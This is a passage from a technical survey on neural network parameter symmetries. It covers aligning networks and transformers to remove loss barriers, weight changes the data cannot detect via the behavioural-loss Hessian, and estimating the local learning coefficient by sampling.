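All three methods removed the barrier between networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Ainsworth and colleagues also reported the first zero barrier between independently trained ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, on the small colour images of CIFAR-10. On the much larger ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier by 67%.

Width strongly affects how well matching works. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) point out that the zero-barrier ResNets used layer normalisation and were 16 to 32 times wider than usual, although later work extended the result to other kinds of normalisation and to none. In their own ResNets, the barrier stayed large after matching at both the standard width and twice that width. *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024) reports similar limits for a matching method based on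 gradient descent. The method left a small barrier between two-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and a substantial one between VGG networks, an older convolutional design.

*BUMP* also suggests that matching brings related features together. When Kiss and colleagues moved wide ResNets a tenth of the way towards a matched partner, test accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points on average. Moving towards the same partner without matching lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, and moving in a random direction barely changed it.

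These methods search only over the order of neurons, so they ignore scale. Suppose we divide the incoming weights of B's second neuron by 10 and multiply its outgoing weight by 10. B still computes the same function, and weight matching finds the same pairs. But the loss halfway between the matched networks is now 13.8, higher than the barrier before any matching. An analyst should therefore balance or normalise the neurons of both networks before interpolating.

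### Aligning transformers

In a transformer, the search also has to cover rotations of the residual stream and the arbitrary matrices M and N inside each attention head. Theus and colleagues first align the streams. They collect the weights that read from or write to the stream into matrices R_A and R_B, with one column per stream coordinate, and find the orthogonal matrix O that minimises ‖R_A − R_B O‖². Rotation does not change the norm of R_B, so this is the same as maximising the trace of Oᵀ R_Bᵀ R_A. If R_Bᵀ R_A has the singular value decomposition USVᵀ, the solution is O = UVᵀ.

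They match heads using the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O, which do not depend on M and N. After the rotation, they score each pair of heads by adding the squared difference between their query-key products to the squared difference between their value-output products. They then solve an assignment problem in each layer to find the pairing with the lowest total score, and another to match the feed-forward neurons. Because these steps depend on one another, the procedure repeats them. In vision transformers, it converged after about five rounds.

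"Learned matching" starts from this result and uses gradient descent to adjust the transformations, lowering the loss of networks near the midpoint between the two originals. Theus and colleagues tested it on vision transformers with six layers, eight heads and a residual stream of width 256, trained from four random seeds on each of two image datasets. They also trained two small GPT-2-style language models, with six layers and width 512, on a collection of books.

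| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 style |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, stream reordered but not rotated | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last two rows show that reordering the stream's coordinates is not enough, as expected if the axes differ from run to run. The learned method hardly changed the order of heads and neurons that weight matching had found, and mostly made small corrections to the rotation.

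The zero barriers are real, since every transformation leaves B's function unchanged. They are weaker evidence that the networks were similar before alignment, because the rotation alone has 32,640 free dimensions and the method used the loss to choose it. A low barrier from weight matching is stronger evidence, because weight matching uses no data. Theus and colleagues also tried "soft" reorderings, which blend several neurons into one. These often improved the midpoint but generally changed B's function, so the comparison was no longer between A and the original B.

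Tran and colleagues, in their 2026 study of position encodings, object that this approach does not align M and N themselves. Two heads can have identical products and still use different internal coordinates, in which case averaging their weight matrices can produce a different head. Their own method first orders the heads. For each pair it then finds the matrix U that minimises

‖W_Q^A − W_Q^B Uᵀ‖² + ‖W_K^A − W_K^B U⁻¹‖²,

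and it does the same for values and outputs. With rotary encoding, the query-key search splits into a separate small problem for each frequency pair.

To test the method, they reset parts of a trained transformer, retrained only those parts from different random starts, and measured the barrier between the results. When they reset just the first attention layer of models with six layers and four heads, ordering the heads without aligning their internal coordinates left 62 to 91% of the original barrier, while the full method left about 7 to 12%. The method's choice of head order ranked between second and fifth best, on average, among the 24 possible orders.

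When they reset all the attention and feed-forward layers, the barrier disappeared only on small datasets. It remained on ImageNet and on three large text collections, including WikiText-103, even after they tried many head orders and seeds. They suggest that larger models and datasets may make the loss landscape too complex for linear connectivity.

A later result suggests that the barriers in the earlier study were at least partly due to a poor search. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, transform both models instead of moving one towards the other. They reached a barrier near zero between language models with 160 million parameters, tested on WikiText. For a large vision transformer, ImageNet accuracy stayed above 69% along the whole line between the two models. Language models with billions of parameters still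 had small barriers. The models and training differ from those of the earlier study, so these results do not show that its barriers would have vanished too.

| Method | Symmetries it searches | Symmetries it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Ainsworth and colleagues | order of neurons | scales, rotations |
| Theus and colleagues | rotation of the stream, order of heads and neurons | M and N inside each head |
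| Tran and colleagues | order of heads and neurons, M and N | rotation of the stream |
| Li and Shen | rotation and scale of the stream, M and N, scales in feed-forward layers | none of the standard ones, but it fixes the order of heads and neurons early |

Ignoring the rotation does less harm when most of the model is frozen, because the frozen weights fix the stream's axes. None of these methods looks for the extra freedom that exists only at particular weight values, such as when a neuron never fires.

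### Neurons that keep their place

Matching would be unnecessary if each neuron played the same role in every run. Lim and colleagues come close to this by keeping some of the incoming weights in their networks fixed at random values. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) investigate why some ways of breaking the symmetry work and others fail.

They compared ordinary networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with two versions of the fixed-weight design, one with large fixed weights and one with all fixed weights set to zero. Both versions rule out exact reordering, but without matching, the barrier was low only when the fixed weights were large, and only somewhat low for ResNets. The networks with zeros behaved much like ordinary ones, and matching lowered their barrier about as well as it did for ordinary networks.

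Inputs are often correlated, so a neuron with no connection to one pixel can recover its brightness from neighbouring pixels. Two neurons with different missing inputs can therefore still learn each other's functions on the data. Large fixed weights make such a swap harder, because the trainable weights would have to cancel them. If the data vary in only k independent directions, only the part of the fixed weights that lies in those directions affects a neuron's output. With few directions and many neurons, some neurons will have nearly the same effective fixed weights, which makes them easier to swap. For m neurons, the paper shows that the smallest gap between two neurons' effective fixed weights is, with high probability, at least of order √k · m^(−2/k). For 64 neurons, this expression equals 0.02 at k = 2, 1.0 at k = 8 and 4.4 at k = 32.

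Bürgin and colleagues trained networks of this width on artificial data with those three values of k. Without matching, accuracy at the midpoint fell by 46.4, 15.7 and 6.1 percentage points respectively. Each figure comes from only two pairs of networks, but the drops follow the predicted order. The experiments concern only the order of neurons, and the researchers leave richer symmetries to future work.

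Their test for stable roles also works on ordinary networks. It adds up the correlations between the activations of neurons with the same number in both networks, then compares the total with the totals for the best matching and a random matching. If the original numbering does almost as well as the best matching, the analyst can compare the networks neuron by neuron without reordering them first. However, the large fixed weights that keep roles stable also limit what a neuron can learn.

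### What a low barrier shows

A low barrier after alignment shows that the two solutions lie in one connected region of low loss, but not that they are equivalent. In the three-neuron example, A and B have no barrier after matching, but A outputs −3 and B outputs −4 at (−1, 1), an input outside the training data. A zero barrier also does not identify the right pairs of neurons, since the inferior matching with a score of 35 removes the barrier too. To claim that two networks differ only by a symmetry, the analyst has to show that their weights agree after alignment, up to rounding error.

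The networks may even rely on different features of the input. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the training data and the target is their common value. A linear model with weights (1, 0) uses only x₁, and one with weights (0, 1) uses only x₂. Any average of the two also fits the data perfectly, so the barrier is zero. But if x₂ becomes unreliable, the second model fails while the first is unaffected.

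In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) define two models as mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their performance intact. To produce dissimilar models, they added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, whose position gave away the correct label. A ResNet trained on these images relied on the box and did much worse when the box moved to a random place, while a ResNet trained on ordinary images ignored it. The researchers found curved low-loss paths between the two models but no straight one, even after they reordered the neurons. Low-loss paths in general are therefore poor evidence of a shared mechanism.

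They conjecture that two networks have different mechanisms if no straight low-loss path connects them, even after allowing for symmetries. They prove this only for a simplified model with one hidden layer and support it with experiments for other models. They do not claim the converse, and give linear models as a counterexample.

In their experiments, a model that relied on the box usually still relied on it after fine-tuning on images without the box at a small or medium learning rate, and it usually stayed linearly connected to the original. One such model was first trained on images of which 60% contained the box. After fine-tuning at a small learning rate, it classified 75.8% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was 17.5% when the box was in a random place and 90.1% when the box was correct but the rest of the picture came from another image. An analyst who wants to know whether two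 networks share a mechanism should therefore change the relevant feature of the input and compare how they respond.

### When a barrier remains

Anyone can confirm a low barrier by checking the aligned weights, but a high one may only mean that the search missed a better alignment. Ainsworth and colleagues say that a failed search cannot rule out a good reordering, and Tran and colleagues know of no general way to certify that an alignment is the best possible. *Git Re-Basin* constructs solutions that no reordering can connect without a barrier, although ordinary training would not be expected to find them.

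An analyst can test the alignment method on a problem with a known answer by applying a random combination of symmetries to a copy of network A, adding a little noise to the copy's weights, and using the method to align it with the original. If a barrier remains between the two, the method is too weak for its failure on network B to be informative. Success is less conclusive, because a near-copy is easier to align than an independently trained network.

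The analyst can next strengthen the search by adding the symmetries it ignored, starting from several initial alignments, and transforming both networks. If the barrier keeps falling as the search improves, at least part of it was due to the search. In the vision transformers of Theus and colleagues, learned matching reduced the barrier to zero within one or two passes over the data when it started from weight matching, but a barrier remained after 15 passes when it did not. For a small component, the analyst can try every possible alignment, as Tran and colleagues did with the 24 orders of four heads.

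If further alignment no longer lowers the loss barrier, evidence of a real difference between the networks has to come from their behaviour. Moving the box would have distinguished the two ResNets of Lubana and colleagues even without a record of their training. If two networks respond alike to every change the analyst tries, the barrier remains unexplained. This is often the case with narrow networks, which Ainsworth and colleagues found to train in similar ways even though matching could not connect them. They suggest that either the search fails on such networks or the networks are related by something other than reordering their units.

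## Finding weight changes that the data cannot detect

Some weight changes alter a network's function only on inputs outside the dataset, so no list of exact symmetries includes them. An analyst who overlooks these changes may settle on one description of a neuron when several fit the data.

### Two networks that agree on the data

Suppose a network computes

y = 2 ReLU(x₁) + 5 ReLU(x₂),

and x₁ and x₂ have the same sign on every input in the dataset. A second network computes

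y = 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 3 ReLU(x₂).

When both inputs are positive, the second network outputs 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₂ = 2x₁ + 5x₂, the same as the first. When both inputs are negative, both networks output zero. But at (3, −1), the first network outputs 6 and the second outputs 4.

Neuron 1 responds to x₁ and ignores x₂ in the first network, but responds to their sum in the second. Running both networks at (3, −1) is enough to tell them apart. If they were related by an exact symmetry, no experiment on inputs and outputs could favour one description of the neuron over the other, and the choice would be a matter of convention. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues use the term data-dependent symmetry for a change that preserves the outputs only on a given batch of data. An exact symmetry preserves the outputs on every batch, but a change that preserves them on one batch may not be an exact symmetry.

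To explain the network's behaviour on the dataset, it is enough to say what the two networks share, which is that the output is 2x₁ + 5x₂ for positive inputs and zero for negative ones. An explanation meant to predict behaviour on new inputs also has to include the actual weights, because the difference between 6 and 4 matters there.

### The behavioural loss and its Hessian

Let θ* be the trained weights, θ a changed setting and n the number of inputs in the dataset. The behavioural loss is

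L_B(θ) = (1/n) Σₓ ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖².

This loss is zero exactly when the two weight settings give the same output on every input in the dataset. It always has a minimum at the trained weights, even if training stopped before the ordinary loss reached a minimum.

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of this loss, shows where to look for free directions, along which the outputs on the dataset do not change. Let g_k(x) be the gradient of output k on input x with respect to all the weights. Differentiating L_B twice produces a term with these gradients and a term multiplied by f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x), which is zero at θ*. What remains is

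H = (2/n) Σₓ Σ_k g_k(x) g_k(x)ᵀ.

Bushnaq and colleagues, who introduced this analysis in a 2024 paper, omit the factor of 2, but this does not change which eigenvalues are zero. H is a Gram matrix, meaning that each entry is a dot product. The entry for two weights is calculated by multiplying each output's sensitivity to one weight by its sensitivity to the other, then adding the products over all outputs and all inputs in the dataset. For any direction d, dᵀHd is proportional to the sum of the squares of g_k(x) · d, so it is zero only if every output has zero slope along d on every input.

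The first network in the example has six weights. On the four inputs (1, 2), (2, 1), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1), its Hessian has the eigenvalues 135, 15, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Moving the weights along one of the zero-curvature directions produces the second network by raising neuron 1's weight on x₂ from 0 to 1 and lowering neuron 2's outgoing weight from 5 to 3.

Each gradient also splits into two factors. If W_ij is the weight from neuron j to neuron i in the next layer, h_j is neuron j's activation and p_i is neuron i's sum before the activation function, the chain rule gives

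∂f_k/∂W_ij = (∂f_k/∂p_i) · h_j.

The first factor is an entry of the Jacobian, the table of slopes of the outputs with respect to the sums. At (1, 2), for example, the output's slope with respect to neuron 1's sum is 2 and the activation x₂ is 2, so its slope with respect to neuron 1's weight on x₂ is 2 × 2 = 4. Linear dependence in either factor makes the gradients linearly dependent.

### Three sources of free directions

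Activations in a layer may be linearly dependent. If h₃ = h₁ + h₂ on every input in the dataset, adding any multiple of (1, 1, −1) to the incoming weights of a next-layer neuron leaves its weighted input sum unchanged on those inputs. The weights (4, 1, 2), (3, 0, 3) and (6, 3, 0) all give 6h₁ + 3h₂, although the neuron appears to depend on all three activations with the first set, only on h₁ and h₃ with the second, and only on h₁ and h₂ with the third. The multiple can differ between next-layer neurons, so each linear relation adds one degree of freedom per next-layer neuron. A bias acts as a weight on a constant activation of 1, so a neuron whose activation never varies on the data also creates a relation.

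The Jacobians may be dependent instead. In the shared-sign example, the output's slopes with respect to the two neurons' sums are 2 and 5 on positive inputs and zero on negative ones, so five times the first always equals twice the second. For any small vector a, adding 5a to neuron 1's incoming weights and subtracting 2a from neuron 2's therefore leaves the output unchanged. With a = (0, 0.1), the incoming weights become (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.8), and the output on positive inputs is still 2x₁ + 5x₂. The vector a has one entry for each neuron in the layer below, so each relation among the Jacobians gives that many undetectable directions of weight change.

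It may not be possible to combine changes along all these directions, because the Hessian only describes the loss near the trained weights. For example, a neuron with a single input x, incoming weight w and outgoing weight v contributes v · ReLU(wx). If both weights are zero, changing either one alone has no effect, but changing both does. The Hessian therefore shows two free directions, even though the behavioural loss is zero only when w or v is zero. Bushnaq and colleagues call such free directions "interacting".

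Neurons can also be synchronised, meaning that they are active on exactly the same inputs in the dataset. On those inputs their ReLUs have no effect, so the neurons can be mixed like those of a layer without an activation function. If W₁ holds their incoming weights and W₂ their outgoing ones, replacing W₁ by CW₁ and W₂ by W₂C⁻¹ preserves the outputs, provided that C is invertible and has no negative entries. The lack of negative entries ensures that the mixed neurons are still active on the same inputs. In the example, the matrix C with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) turns the first network into the second.

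Negative entries can also work, but the free direction ends at a limit that the Hessian does not show. If C has the rows (1, −0.4) and (0, 1), neuron 1 still switches on for the right two of the four inputs. With −0.6 in place of −0.4, it is off at (1, 2) and on at (−1, −2), and the outputs at both inputs change by 0.4.

A block of m synchronised neurons has m² free directions if their incoming weight vectors are linearly independent. These include the m ordinary rescalings, so a synchronised pair has four free directions, two of which are rescalings. The always-on neurons in the earlier list of symmetries are an extreme case because they are synchronised on all possible inputs.

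If two attention heads in a layer have the same attention pattern on every text in the dataset, an analyst can also mix their value vectors and undo the mixing in their output matrices without changing the layer's output on those texts. This adds 2d_h² free directions to the d_h² that each head of size d_h already has, or 8,192 more for a pair of heads of size 64. The mixing matrix C needs no sign condition because no activation function acts on the values. For example, if two heads both attend to the previous token, an analyst can move the information they copy from one head to the other, so the data may not determine which head copies what.

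### Avoiding double counting

The counts for the three sources overlap, so they cannot simply be added. In the shared-sign example, the synchronised pair provides four free directions, which already include the two provided by the relation between its Jacobians. Adding four and two would imply that all six weights are free, but the output depends on the weights.

Bushnaq and colleagues correct for one kind of double counting. If the activations entering a layer are dependent, some of the mixing in a synchronised block repeats freedom already counted, so they replace m² with s², where s is the number of linearly independent sums that the block's neurons produce over the dataset. They describe the three sources as a starting point, not a complete list.

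To first order, the total number of free directions is the number of weights minus the rank of the matrix of output gradients. This is the rank used earlier to measure functional dimension, but computed on the dataset's inputs. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) calls it the batch functional dimension. In the example, the rank is 2, which leaves 6 − 2 = 4 free directions. Two of these are rescalings, and the other two exist only because of the data.

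The Hessian of a large network is too big to store, but the analyst can instead use the matrix of dot products between the output gradients for different inputs. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes that this matrix, called the empirical neural tangent kernel, has the same rank as the Hessian. For a network with a million weights and 10 outputs, evaluated on 1,000 inputs, the kernel has 10,000 rows, while the Hessian has a million.

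### What weight decay favours

Networks that agree on the data can differ in their sum of squared weights, which weight decay penalises. After balancing, each neuron's share of this sum is twice the product of the length of its incoming weight vector and the size of its outgoing weight, as in the earlier two-neuron example. Theiss and colleagues prove that if the contributions of neurons sharing a switching boundary all have the same sign, no other symmetry they consider can lower the total further. Each network in the shared-sign example therefore has a minimal total under these symmetries.

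| Network | Lowest sum of squared weights | Output at (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ReLU(x₁) + 5 ReLU(x₂) | 14 | 6 |
| 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 3 ReLU(x₂) | 11.7 | 4 |
| ReLU(2x₁ + 5x₂) | 10.8 | 1 |

The third network also agrees with the others on the data, and no network of this kind that does so has a smaller weight decay penalty. Multiplying each neuron's incoming weight vector by its outgoing weight gives vectors that must add up to (2, 5), and the sum of their lengths is smallest when they all point the same way. Weak weight decay should therefore move the first network slowly towards the third without changing its outputs on the data, much like the late phase of grokking that Kim derived. Neuron 1 would gradually come to respond to x₂ as well as x₁.

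In this example, the solutions with the lowest weight-decay penalty all compute the same function, but they can split it between the two neurons in any proportion. Weight decay therefore determines the output, (3, −1), but not how much each neuron contributes. It selects that output because it favours small weights, so the output need not be correct outside the dataset.

Weight decay has a similar effect on linearly dependent activations. Of all the weights that give 6h₁ + 3h₂ when h₃ = h₁ + h₂, (3, 0, 3) has the smallest sum of squares. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that choosing the smallest weights makes the neuron insensitive to variation that did not occur in training. If h₁ and h₂ each rise by 1 and h₃ falls by 1, the weighted sum changes by 3 with weights (4, 1, 2) but stays the same with (3, 0, 3).

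Under plain gradient descent, the part of the weights that the data do not constrain shrinks only through weight decay, and it does so slowly. With a decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.001, it halves about every 6,900 steps. Adam's updates can add some of it back. An analyst therefore cannot assume that a trained network has reached the smallest weight penalty among solutions that fit the data equally well.

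### How the verdict changes with the dataset

Adding inputs can turn a free direction into a constrained one. For the first network in the example, the counts are as follows.

| Dataset | Rank | Free directions |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) only | 1 | 5 |
| (1, 2), (2, 1) and their negatives | 2 | 4 |
| The same, plus (3, −1) | 3 | 3 |
| The same, plus (3, −1) and (−1, 3) | 4 | 2 |

With one positive and one negative input, the only undetectable weight changes left are the two rescalings. Inputs that all share a sign could not have raised the rank above 2, however many there were. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* makes a similar point for most weight settings. Once a linear region of the input space contains enough points in general position (one more than the number of input dimensions), further points in that region do not raise the rank. An analyst who wants to remove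 false freedom should therefore look for inputs that produce new combinations of active and inactive neurons.

In *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024) measured this rank in networks trained on handwritten digits. On both the training and the test images, the rank was well below the largest value that other inputs could produce, which stayed close to the number of parameters. The rank on the data also fell during training. Much of the freedom in these networks therefore came from the images rather than the architecture, and it extended to the test images. Reordering or rescaling the neurons does not change the measured rank, so these results do not depend on which of the equivalent sets of weights is used.

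When a dataset is very small, almost all of a network's weights can be changed without affecting its outputs on that data, and almost none of this freedom reflects what the network has learned. Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, show how to make such changes in a network with one hidden layer while preserving its outputs on k inputs. They pick k hidden neurons whose activations on those inputs are linearly independent, and change the weights of the other neurons freely. They then solve a linear system for the outgoing weights of the k chosen neurons, so that these cancel the effect on the outputs. With 1,000 hidden neurons, 100 input dimensions and 10 outputs, preserving the outputs on 16 inputs leaves (1,000 − 16) × 110 = 108,240 free dimensions out of 110,000 weights.

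The researchers also trained a separate neural network to find such changes and tested the changed weights on new inputs. The output errors below are relative to the typical output size.

| Network | Protected inputs | Error on protected inputs | Error on fresh inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer sigmoid | 1 | 0.004% | 11% |
| Two-layer sigmoid | 2 | 0.01% | 1.1% |
| Three-layer tanh | 24 | 0.08% | 0.36% |

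The rows come from different networks and changes of different sizes, so they do not isolate the effect of dataset size. But in each case the altered weights did worse on fresh inputs. In Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, the error was about 15 times larger on unrelated text than on the protected 16-token passage. Both errors were tiny because the edit changed the selected weights by only about 0.07%.

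### Near-dependence and cutoffs

Activations in a trained network are rarely exactly dependent, but if they vary little in one direction, the weights on that direction can change with little effect on the output. If the activations in that direction have a typical size of 0.01 and the output responds to the next neuron's sum with a slope of 1, changing the weight on this direction by 1 gives a behavioural loss of 0.0001. Approximate synchrony also allows changes with a small loss. If one input in a hundred were (3, −1) and the two coordinates of each other input shared a sign, replacing the first network by the second would give a loss of 2²/100 = 0.04. How much loss to tolerate is a choice made in measuring degeneracy.

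Small eigenvalues are harder to interpret than zeros because rescaling changes curvature, an issue also raised in the debate over flat minima. In the example, multiplying neuron 1's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 changes the nonzero eigenvalues from 135 and 15 to about 357 and 21, while the four zeros remain. An analyst should balance or normalise the neurons before applying a cutoff, or base the cutoff on the change in the outputs.

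A direction that is nearly flat on average may matter a lot for a few inputs. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on a language model with 7 billion parameters in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. For a given weight matrix, they computed two other matrices by averaging over about 20 million tokens, one from pairwise products of the incoming activations and one from pairwise products of the gradients on the output side. An eigenvector from each matrix together define a direction in weight space, and the product of their eigenvalues estimates the loss curvature in that direction. For a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix, this approximation replaces a Hessian of 10¹² entries with two matrices of a million entries each. It assumes that activations and gradients vary independently.

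They computed the gradients for labels drawn from the model's own predictions, so the curvature, like a behavioural loss, measures how fast those predictions change. Then they removed the flattest components from two of the weight matrices in each of three feedforward layers, keeping the components that carried 60% of the total curvature.

| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
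| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions answered from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

On one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that each memorised passage relies on its own direction in weight space, along which the loss is sharply curved for that passage and flat for almost everything else. Averaging the loss over many texts hides this curvature. The same may hold for rarely mentioned facts. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%, while accuracy on common relations hardly fell.

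The edit was severe, since the discarded components carried 40% of the curvature. It raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 19.0 to 22.8, so these directions were not strictly free. But an analyst who dismissed them as noise based on an average would have dismissed part of the model's arithmetic.

### Testing a supposed free direction

The analyst first needs three sets of inputs: one for finding the directions, a fresh set of the same kind, and a set chosen to break regularities in the data. In the example, the third set would contain inputs of mixed sign. The analyst runs the first set through the network and records, for each layer, the activations that enter the layer and the Jacobians of the network's outputs with respect to the layer's sums. Averaging the products of activations gives one Gram matrix, and averaging the products of Jacobians gives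 another. Eigenvalues below the cutoff identify the candidate directions.

Analyzing one weight matrix at a time misses directions that change several matrices at once. In the shared-sign example, it finds only two of the four directions and misses the one that leads to the second network. The analyst should therefore also compare which neurons are active on which inputs, and group those that match or nearly match. This can still miss some changes. In the three-layer tanh networks, Zhao and colleagues found changes to the first and last weight matrices that compensated for each other while the middle one stayed fixed, although only two of their five attempts met all the accuracy requirements. If the full gradient matrix is small enough to use, its rank accounts for such changes.

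The analyst then moves the weights along each candidate. A tiny step gives no information beyond the Hessian, so the step should be comparable in size to the weights themselves. The analyst should also try several candidates together in case they interact, and compare the results with a random change of the same length. In Pythia-1B, a random change disturbed the outputs on the protected passage about 129 times as much as the learned change. Keeping the change to one neuron's incoming weights but omitting the compensation disturbed them 49 times as much, so the learned change's small error was not just due to the neuron being unimportant.

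| Outputs on the first set | Fresh inputs of the same kind | Inputs that break the regularity | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same | an exact symmetry, or a difference that no test has reached |
| Same | Same | Different | the data lack the inputs that would decide |
| Same | Different | Different | the first set was too small |
| Different | – | – | the step was too long or the cutoff too loose |

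The analyst should check how much a weight change alters the output on each input, as well as on average. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) did this in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* for a toy network that stores five input features in two hidden dimensions. Moving the weights along one of the directions they found mainly changed the outputs on samples in which a particular feature was active. On a dataset without that feature, the same move would have seemed to have almost no effect, and the analyst would have had no sign that the direction carried one of the network's five computations.

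## Measuring how degenerate a trained network is

Counting free directions can overstate how much freedom a network has, because the weights may be free to move in either of two directions but not in both at once. The local learning coefficient is a better measure. It describes how quickly the volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as the limit on the loss falls. The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many weight settings give the same predictions.

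### Free directions that interfere

One example is the earlier neuron whose incoming weight w₁ and outgoing weight w₂ are both zero. Without the ReLU, and with squared inputs that average 1 on the dataset, the behavioural loss is w₁²w₂². The Hessian again has two free directions, but moving both weights to 0.5 raises the loss to 0.0625. The settings with zero loss form a cross made of the two coordinate axes, so the network has only one degree of freedom.

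Bushnaq and colleagues contrast this with a three-weight network whose loss is w₁². In that network, w₂ and w₃ can take any values without changing the loss, so the zero-loss settings form a plane and both degrees of freedom are real. The Hessian also makes a weight with loss w⁴ look free at w = 0, although any change from zero raises the loss.

### The volume of low-loss weights

Take a small ball around the trained weights, and let V(ε) be the volume of the settings in it whose loss is less than ε above the loss at the centre. If no setting in the ball has a lower loss than the centre, then for small ε

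V(ε) ≈ C ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where C is a constant and m is a whole number, often 1. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Sumio Watanabe discovered this law for whole models, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single trained network. One can also write the coefficient as a slope:

λ = limit of ε · d(log V)/dε as ε goes to 0.

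A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so the network is more degenerate.

In the simplest case, k of the N weights each add a quadratic term to the loss and the others have no effect. The k relevant weights must then lie in a region whose width in every direction is proportional to √ε. The volume of this region is proportional to ε^(k/2), so λ = k/2. Steeper curvature reduces C but not λ. For example, the losses w² and 100w² both have λ = 1/2.

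For the cross, the low-loss area inside the square from −1 to 1 is 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Twice λ is 1, so one of the two weights is left free. The table compares several loss functions of two weights.

| Loss | Zero Hessian eigenvalues | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 0 | 1 |
| w₁² | 1 | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂² | 2 | 1/2 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 2 | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 2 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |

The last four losses have the same Hessian, but their coefficients range from 1/2 to 0.

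The coefficient agrees with the earlier count of free directions when the rank of the output gradients stays constant near the trained weights. In that case λ is half the rank, as Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) prove in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. In the earlier example of two neurons whose inputs always shared a sign, the rank was 2, so λ = 1. Adding the two inputs of mixed sign raised the rank to 4 and therefore λ to 2. The rank is not constant near the center of the cross, because the gradient of w₁w₂ is (w₂, w₁), which has rank 0 at the origin and rank 1 everywhere else.

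Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves λ unchanged. Such a change multiplies small volumes by factors that stay between two positive limits, so it can change C but not the exponent. Rescaling a ReLU neuron can therefore make a minimum look arbitrarily sharp without changing λ. But *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that enlarging the ball can lower λ, though not raise it, because the most degenerate point in the ball determines the value.

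### The answer depends on the resolution

The limit in the definition takes account of differences in loss that are too small to matter in practice. Training stops after finitely many steps, so some of a network's weights may reflect unfinished learning. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore measure the slope at a chosen loss ε instead of taking the limit:

λ(ε) = ε · d(log V)/dε.

They illustrate the difference with a single weight whose loss is c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. Taken alone, the quadratic term would allow |w| up to √ε/c and the quartic term up to ε^(1/4). The smaller limit dominates, and the crossover is at ε = c⁴, where the two are equal.

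For c = 0.1, the crossover is at a loss of about 0.0001. If w is the largest weight allowed at loss ε, the exact slope is (c² + w²)/(2c² + 4w²).

| Loss limit ε | Largest allowed w | λ(ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.251 |
| 0.01 | 0.308 | 0.262 |
| 0.0001 | 0.079 | 0.362 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00995 | 0.495 |

The coefficient is near 1/4 when the loss is well above the crossover and near 1/2 when it is well below. Bushnaq and colleagues give the crossover as c^(1/4), which would be 0.56 here. If that were right, the coefficient would already be near 1/2 at a loss of 0.01, but it is 0.26, so the exponent appears to be inverted.

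They define the effective parameter count as 2λ(ε), using the behavioural loss, and conjecture that a description of the network with all such freedom removed would need this many parameters. The single weight in the example counts as about half a parameter at coarse resolution and one at fine resolution. How to choose ε remains an open problem. They suggest fitting it to the question, for example by using the variation between training runs when comparing networks trained from different random starts.

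### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can compute the volume directly for a network with millions of weights, but the average loss of randomly sampled weights reveals the exponent. Suppose we draw weights with a probability density proportional to e^(−τL), where L is the rise in loss above the trained weights. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the volume between ε and ε + dε is proportional to ε^(λ−1) dε, so the average rise is

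∫ ε^λ e^(−τε) dε / ∫ ε^(λ−1) e^(−τε) dε = λ/τ.

Multiplying the average rise by τ therefore gives λ. τ also sets the resolution. In the c²w² + w⁴ example, τ = 10,000 gives an estimate of 0.37, close to the 0.36 in the table for a loss of 1/τ.

Lau and colleagues set τ = n/log n for n training examples, and add a penalty (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² that keeps the samples near the trained weights w*. They draw the samples with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). At each step, the weights move a little downhill on the loss of a small random batch, a little back towards w*, and by a small random amount:

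change in w = (h/2) · [−τ ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)] + noise of variance h.

Each setting can spoil the estimate.

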